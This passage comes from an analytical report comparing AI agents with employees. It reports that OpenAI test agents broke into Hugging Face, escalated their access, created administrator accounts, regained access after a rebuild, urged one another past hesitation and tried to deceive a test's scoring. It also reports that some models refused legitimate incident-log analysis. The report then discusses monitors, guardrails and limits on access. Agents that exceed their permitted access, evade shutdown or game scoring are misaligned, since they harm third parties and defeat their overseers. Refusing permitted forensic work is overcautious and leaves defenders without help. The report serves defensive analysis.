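Two thirds of the activity took place at the weekend. The surge followed the agents' discovery of a way in before dawn on Saturday, so they probably did not choose the weekend deliberately. An employee who worked nine to five on weekdays would have been at work for only about 21 of the 108 hours. After finding the way in, that employee might have gone to bed and returned to it on Monday, when Hugging Face's staff would also have been at work.

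OpenAI's three alerts also came at weekends. The network scan was on a Saturday, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July were on Sundays. Three alerts are too few to show a pattern, but each arrived outside normal working hours while the agents continued at full speed.

Agents sometimes asked one another for approval but allowed little time for thought. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, heard nothing and went ahead. OpenAI reports another case in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but dropped its objections after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A supervisor reading the board would have had only minutes to understand the proposal and step in.

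### Authority on paper and in practice

On paper, these agents had little authority and less power to do harm than an accounts clerk who can pay invoices. They worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and, until the rebuild, shared a credential for fetching software packages. But by 13 July they had obtained administrator access at Hugging Face and credentials for its private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They could reach 181 devices through the private network, according to noze.

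Some of that reach came from previously unknown security flaws, but much of it came from ordinary carelessness with access. Strangers had left the first 14 Hugging Face credentials in public view. A set-up mistake had given one of Hugging Face's internal accounts administrator rights over several clusters. Like the token at PocketOS, the account allowed far more than its purpose required. Each system the agents entered held credentials for other systems, so the agents gained more access as they worked.

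Delegated authority includes whatever an agent can technically do, so OpenAI had delegated much more than it knew. The cap on losses in the earlier formula therefore depends partly on the agent's skill. Two holders of the same password can have very different caps if only one can find the flaws that lead from it to other systems. A professional security tester is the fair human comparison, and might have found a similar route. But a tester would normally know which systems the job covered, and could face prosecution for entering others. Many of the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway.

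On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down an agent is not enough if the credentials it collected still work, which is why Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

### One agent and seven hundred

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues.

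The agents could search in parallel because there were so many of them. When one found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds dropped other projects to pursue it. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents took risks that could ruin their own test results so that others could learn from the outcome. An agent working alone would gain nothing from an experiment if the result appeared only after its run had ended.

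The cooperation was also wasteful. Agents overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to wait and mixed up one another's identities. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved several things that even a long-running agent could not have done alone, but most of their examples involve attempts to deceive the test's scoring system. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall. In the attack on Hugging Face, having many agents may have affected the speed more than it affected what could be done. A single agent taking two actions a minute without a break would need about six days to take 17,600 actions, compared with four and a half days for the group. It would also have had to work out for itself everything the others had posted.

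Individual agents often took the crucial steps. The agent that found the 14 credentials on Friday morning was also the first to make a Hugging Face server reveal internal data, 19 hours later. It was not working entirely alone, since it had probably started looking for credentials because of a request on the board, but the discovery itself took only one agent. That agent also worked through the night, when an employee would have slept.

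The agent that handed out so many assignments introduced itself on Thursday morning and was still giving orders during the attack on Saturday. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. That fits the concern that long runs raise the share of acts that diverge, although part of the effect may be that agents with more time have more chances to discover the board.

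Impossible tasks made this worse. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An employee with an impossible assignment can tell a manager and stop work, but these agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for getting round a restriction.

To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had also run the agents without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, or the automatic review of risky actions. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its normal instructions and software could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems during the same test. That result comes from the company that sells the agents, and it concerns a kind of misconduct the company already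 knew to look for.

If the reduction applied evenly, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. They would have had much less help and might never have found one another. But one agent had found both the credentials and the first way in, so the smaller group might still have broken in.

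## How detection and shutdown have been made faster

An AI agent may be easier to catch and stop than an employee. An employer can log everything the agent does, test it before it starts, cancel its access at any hour, and pause it overnight on a faint suspicion without anyone losing pay or reputation. After the July break-in, investigators could read much of what the agents had written and done, which is more than an employer usually learns about a dishonest employee.

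An employer needs much less evidence to pause an agent than to suspend a person, because a pause costs little. In the earlier fraud example, the fast agent with staff-level access took $265,000 a month, or about $5,400 between six in the evening and nine the next morning. If a night of its work is worth $200 to the firm, pausing it overnight saves money on average whenever the chance that it is stealing exceeds about 4 per cent. If an employer suspended people who each had a 4 per cent chance of being guilty, about 24 out of 25 of them would be innocent.

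An employer can also learn more from testing an agent than from testing a job applicant, because the agent can be tested many more times. If an agent diverges in 0.8 per cent of runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's tests, 373 trial runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. If each run takes half an hour, fifty copies of the agent could finish them all in four hours, whereas no applicant for a clerk's job could sit through 373 trial tasks. But trials reveal only the problems that their tasks provoke.

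Complete logs can be hard to get. The records that Wijk and colleagues received from OpenAI gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for its individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those in the time available, so the investigators had to estimate them. Most records were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Hugging Face relied partly on luck, retrieving some of the agents' logs from the outside computer they were using while it fought off the attack, according to its summary, which Schneier quotes.

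### Using AI to read the evidence

Hugging Face's security software passes its warnings to a language model, which tries to separate real signs of an attack from everyday noise. Hugging Face says this system first revealed the break-in. Its staff then had AI agents work through a log of more than 17,000 events to establish what the attackers had done and which credentials they had touched. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as calling it "impractical" to reconstruct the actions by hand.

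Using AI to sort warnings can shorten detection time. Using it to read the log afterwards shortens the response, because a company that knows which credentials an intruder took can cancel them sooner.

The first use saved less time than it could have. The software combined several weak signals into one clear sign of an attack but did not raise the alert's severity, so nobody on call received a page. This account comes from *The agent was cheating on a test*, a blog post by the security vendor Anzenna that draws on Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Anzenna notes that Hugging Face does not say when the software made the connection, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 58 hours were lost this way.

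For the second use, Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and now advises others to have such a model ready before they need it.

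Attackers' use of AI may cancel out some of these gains. CISA said in an alert on 30 November 2026 that AI attack tools let intruders work faster and against more organisations, though with the same methods as before (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Every failed attempt also leaves evidence that somebody has to interpret. An employer whose own agent goes wrong has an easier job than Hugging Face did, because it knows whose agent it is and where it runs.

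Wijk and colleagues say their investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI analysis agents, though they call those agents "often-unreliable". Many of the 1,300 records they examined were millions of tokens long. If each had been two million tokens, one person reading at normal speed would have needed about 68 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of reports. One agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

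An AI system's errors do less harm when it raises alarms than when it investigates. A person can check a login it flags as suspicious in minutes, but if it summarises a thousand records and omits something important, the reader has no obvious place to look. However, too many false alarms will wear out the people who check them.

### Would OpenAI's usual guardrails have caught the attack?

Based on experiments it ran after the attack, OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in its products would have classified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had switched those guardrails off for the test.

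OpenAI's evaluations indicate that one guardrail, a filter meant to detect dangerous hacking, would have flagged the agents' output in the test. This is weak evidence that the filter would have exposed the break-in, because the test consisted of hacking tasks and the filter would presumably also have flagged agents that were doing exactly what OpenAI had asked.

In OpenAI's automatic review, a second model examines any action that needs special permission before the agent takes it, and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of records from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The company calls these experiments preliminary.

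Flagging most dangerous actions is enough to alert staff, but the actions the reviewer misses still go through. If it catches nine in ten, it will almost certainly catch at least one of an agent's first five, and a person who responds to that warning can stop the run. If nobody responds, an agent that attempts a hundred dangerous actions completes about ten of them. The same happens if staff see the warning but let the test continue, as they did on 27 June.

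How useful the reviewer is also depends on how often it interrupts harmless work. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of runs that go wrong and 1 per cent of those that don't. If 8 runs in 1,000 go wrong, it will catch about 7 of them and raise about 10 false alarms, so most of its warnings will be mistaken.

### Cutting off access

Cancelling a password takes seconds, but an agent may hold more than one. On 19 July an agent created an administrator account, which OpenAI's responders deleted eight hours later. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, according to OpenAI.

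An employer can therefore immediately cancel only the access it knows about. Human employees cause the same problem when they share passwords or keep old ones, but few could open 22 new accounts before anyone noticed. Similarly, Constellation Research points out that an emergency off switch is useful only if someone can see that an agent needs stopping.

OpenAI is building tools that let responders stop every test of a given kind, or every agent of a given type, at once. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if the person on call does not answer an alert within a short time. This would remove the part of the delay that depends on someone being awake, but a missed phone call could end a week-long experiment unnecessarily.

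### Buying time in advance

An employer can also limit the damage in advance. The table applies seven ordinary measures to the wholesaler's agent, which started deleting six entries a minute at 6 p.m. on Friday. Without these measures, the damage became serious at the 500th deleted entry, and the supervisor cancelled the agent's password at ten on Monday.

| Measure | What it changes in the loss model | Result by Monday at ten | Cost in speed |
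|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions become final after 72 hours | Harm time | Every entry recoverable | None for the agent, but unwanted data stays for three days |
| A person confirms each irreversible act | Share of acts that diverge | Nothing deleted unless someone agrees | The agent waits whenever nobody is there |
| At most seven deletions an hour | Acts per hour | 448 entries gone | The agent deletes more slowly than the clerk |
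| At most 100 deletions until a person renews the allowance | Cap on the loss | 100 entries gone | None up to the limit, then a wait |
| The password expires after 30 minutes | Hours active | 180 entries gone | Someone must renew it for longer jobs |
| Two people approve each batch of deletions | Share of acts that diverge | Nothing deleted unless both agree | The agent waits for the slower of the two |
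| Automatic halt after 100 deletions in an hour | Detection and response time | 100 entries gone | A false alarm can stop work all weekend |

A delay has to be longer than the longest period when nobody is checking. A 72-hour delay gives the wholesaler a little over nine hours to intervene, but even that would be too short over a long weekend. Delays also suit deletions better than work that customers or suppliers are waiting for. Holding every payment for three days would protect the firm but annoy its suppliers.

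Requiring confirmation slows an agent little if it covers only irreversible acts. Anthropic classed about one agent action in 125 as irreversible. An agent that acts every ten seconds would reach one about every 21 minutes, and if someone took five minutes to answer each request, it would lose about a fifth of its pace. With nobody to answer at night, it would stop after roughly 21 minutes and wait until morning, so the employer would lose most of the benefit of nonstop operation. The person also has to read each request carefully, which most of Anthropic's paid testers evidently did not do.

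A second approver helps most when both are careful. Two people who each independently refuse 80 per cent of dangerous requests will together stop 96 per cent, but if each refuses only 13.6 per cent, as the testers did, they will stop 25 per cent. In practice, the second person may trust the first. The check works better when there is something definite to compare, as at Knight Capital, where a second technician could have seen that one of the eight servers lacked the new code.

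Limiting the total number of actions an agent can take is usually better than limiting their rate. To keep the loss below 500 entries over 64 hours, the wholesaler would have to slow the agent to seven deletions an hour, which is too slow to be useful. With an allowance of 100 deletions, the agent can work at full speed for 17 minutes before a person needs to renew the allowance. A spending limit works the same way if it can block transactions, which Knight's could not.

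Narrow credentials protect an employer even when no response could be fast enough. Once agents could use an internal credential shared by Hugging Face's clusters, they gained administrator control of two clusters within one second, according to Anzenna. A separate credential for each cluster would have confined the damage to one of them. But someone has to create, track and replace the extra credentials, and an agent must stop and ask for another when its task needs access that its current one doesn't give. When a credential expires, the theft or error it allowed stops even if nobody has noticed, unless the agent can renew the credential without a person.

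### What Railway changed

Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion combined several of these measures. It extended its 48-hour delay to commands and also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab says Railway will reconsider how customers create tokens, so that customers can see how much access each token gives. For AI agents, Railway recommends a connection that uses short-lived tokens and asks the user which projects the agent may access.

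Railway's website could already list proposed changes for the user to review, but the agent's command did not go through the website. A safeguard protects data only if it covers every way an agent can reach it.

The 48-hour delay also covers only the deletion of whole storage volumes. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway keeps copies of. The wholesaler's agent deleted entries inside a list, so the firm would need a delay in the list's own software.

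### Automatic halts in stock markets

Economists have studied the automatic trading halts used by stock exchanges more closely than any comparable safeguard for AI agents. The US system of market-wide halts began in 1988, after share prices fell 22.6 per cent in one day, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020). It stopped trading only once before 2020, in October 1997. The flash crash of 2010 did not trigger it, because the fall stayed below the lowest threshold of 10 per cent. Regulators then lowered that threshold to 7 per cent, with a 15-minute pause, and added separate limits for individual shares.

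The new thresholds halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. The four halts lasted an hour in total, or about 0.7 per cent of that month's trading time. In the loss model, a halt cuts response time to almost nothing.

*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a paper from the exchanges' trade body, found that share prices on average steadied and selling pressure eased when trading resumed after a halt. It also reports lower trading costs. Investment Executive, summarising the same research, says the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the halts, which would make trading more expensive. Both findings could be true if they refer to different measures or different periods after a halt. The trade body's members run the halts, so it has some interest in a favourable result.

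*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one, and reached a mixed but mostly positive conclusion. Immediately after reopening, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices grew. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. Some exchanges also reopened later than others. A firm that runs agents on several systems could have the same problem if one agent resumes work while another it depends on is still paused.

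The studies use records of enormous numbers of trades, but their evidence is limited because they cover only four halts, all within ten days of each other, during the same crisis. Nobody can know how prices would have moved on those days without the halts.

A halt can also make things worse. Traders who expect one may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found the opposite in March 2020, when traders tended to hold back just before the halts. According to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*, China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after four days, when critics blamed them for feeding panic selling. China paused trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent, so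 investors had good reason to sell quickly when trading resumed after the pause.

The magnet effect depends on people fearing they won't be able to sell, so it should matter less for an agent that makes a mistake. Futures markets are a more useful comparison for nonstop work because they also trade overnight. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the overnight limit is a move of 5 per cent in either direction, tighter than the first daytime threshold. An employer could likewise allow an agent 100 deletions while the supervisor is at work and ten after six o'clock.

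### Government guidance

Several governments have begun to advise organisations on agents' identities and permissions. The draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project for NIST, the US standards agency, on how an agent proves its identity, how a person delegates access to it, and how an organisation can later establish who did what. NIST invited comments until 2 April 2026 and plans to produce a practical guide that uses commercially available products, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*. NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls it "potential". NIST has since published further advice, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

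Giving each agent a separate identity would speed up both detection and response. If an agent uses its owner's login, a supervisor who reads the log can't tell whether the agent or the owner made a payment, and cancelling the login also locks out the owner.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and says they may also suit organisations that use such agents. One practice is to shut down undesired activity, and another is to check and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. The agents quickly got back onto the internet after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which shows why the second practice matters.

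The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as ones agents can automate. Choosing such tasks limits the harm each action can do, but leaves much valuable work to people.

### Is broad authority a choice?

Most of these measures restrict what an agent may do, so an organisation can adopt them without having to make the agent itself safer. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader argument that distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. It argues that developers may keep increasing capability, but the organisations that use AI decide how much power to give it and can limit that power with familiar tools such as least privilege, audits and automatic halts.

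The cases support much of this, starting with PocketOS's token. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI also made a design mistake by giving supposedly isolated agents a shared program with network access. Browser makers, by contrast, assume that an attacker will eventually break out of the sandbox, and they prepare for it.

Some limits on the agents' authority worked at Hugging Face. According to Anzenna, every attempt to change the company's cloud set-up failed because the stolen cloud credentials lacked the necessary permissions. But an employee quoted by Forlini said the agents had only asked to simulate the destructive commands, so the incident did not test the limits against a determined attempt at destruction. An organisation also does not fully control the authority of a very skilled agent, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights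 at another company that OpenAI never chose to give them.

The usual reply is that competition leaves organisations less choice than they seem to have. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argued in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to companies that let AI make more of them. For example, a firm that runs its agent only while a supervisor is present, 40 hours a week, gets less than a quarter of the work that a rival gets by running the same agent nonstop. The security chiefs in Townsend's *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (2026) face this problem when they try to restrict agents that have too much access.

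Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have fallen behind. Competition discourages recklessness when customers can see the failures and the company bears the losses, but less so when the damage falls on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face.

Competition also affects some measures more than others. A narrow token or a delayed deletion barely slows an agent, so firms that adopt them lose little to rivals. Overnight confirmation slows an agent much more, and firms are likely to abandon it first. A legal requirement can remove that disadvantage by binding every firm. US brokers must all control the risks of their market access, so none loses customers to a faster rival by setting limits. Knight was subject to that rule in 2012 but still had no working limit on the account that ruined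 it.
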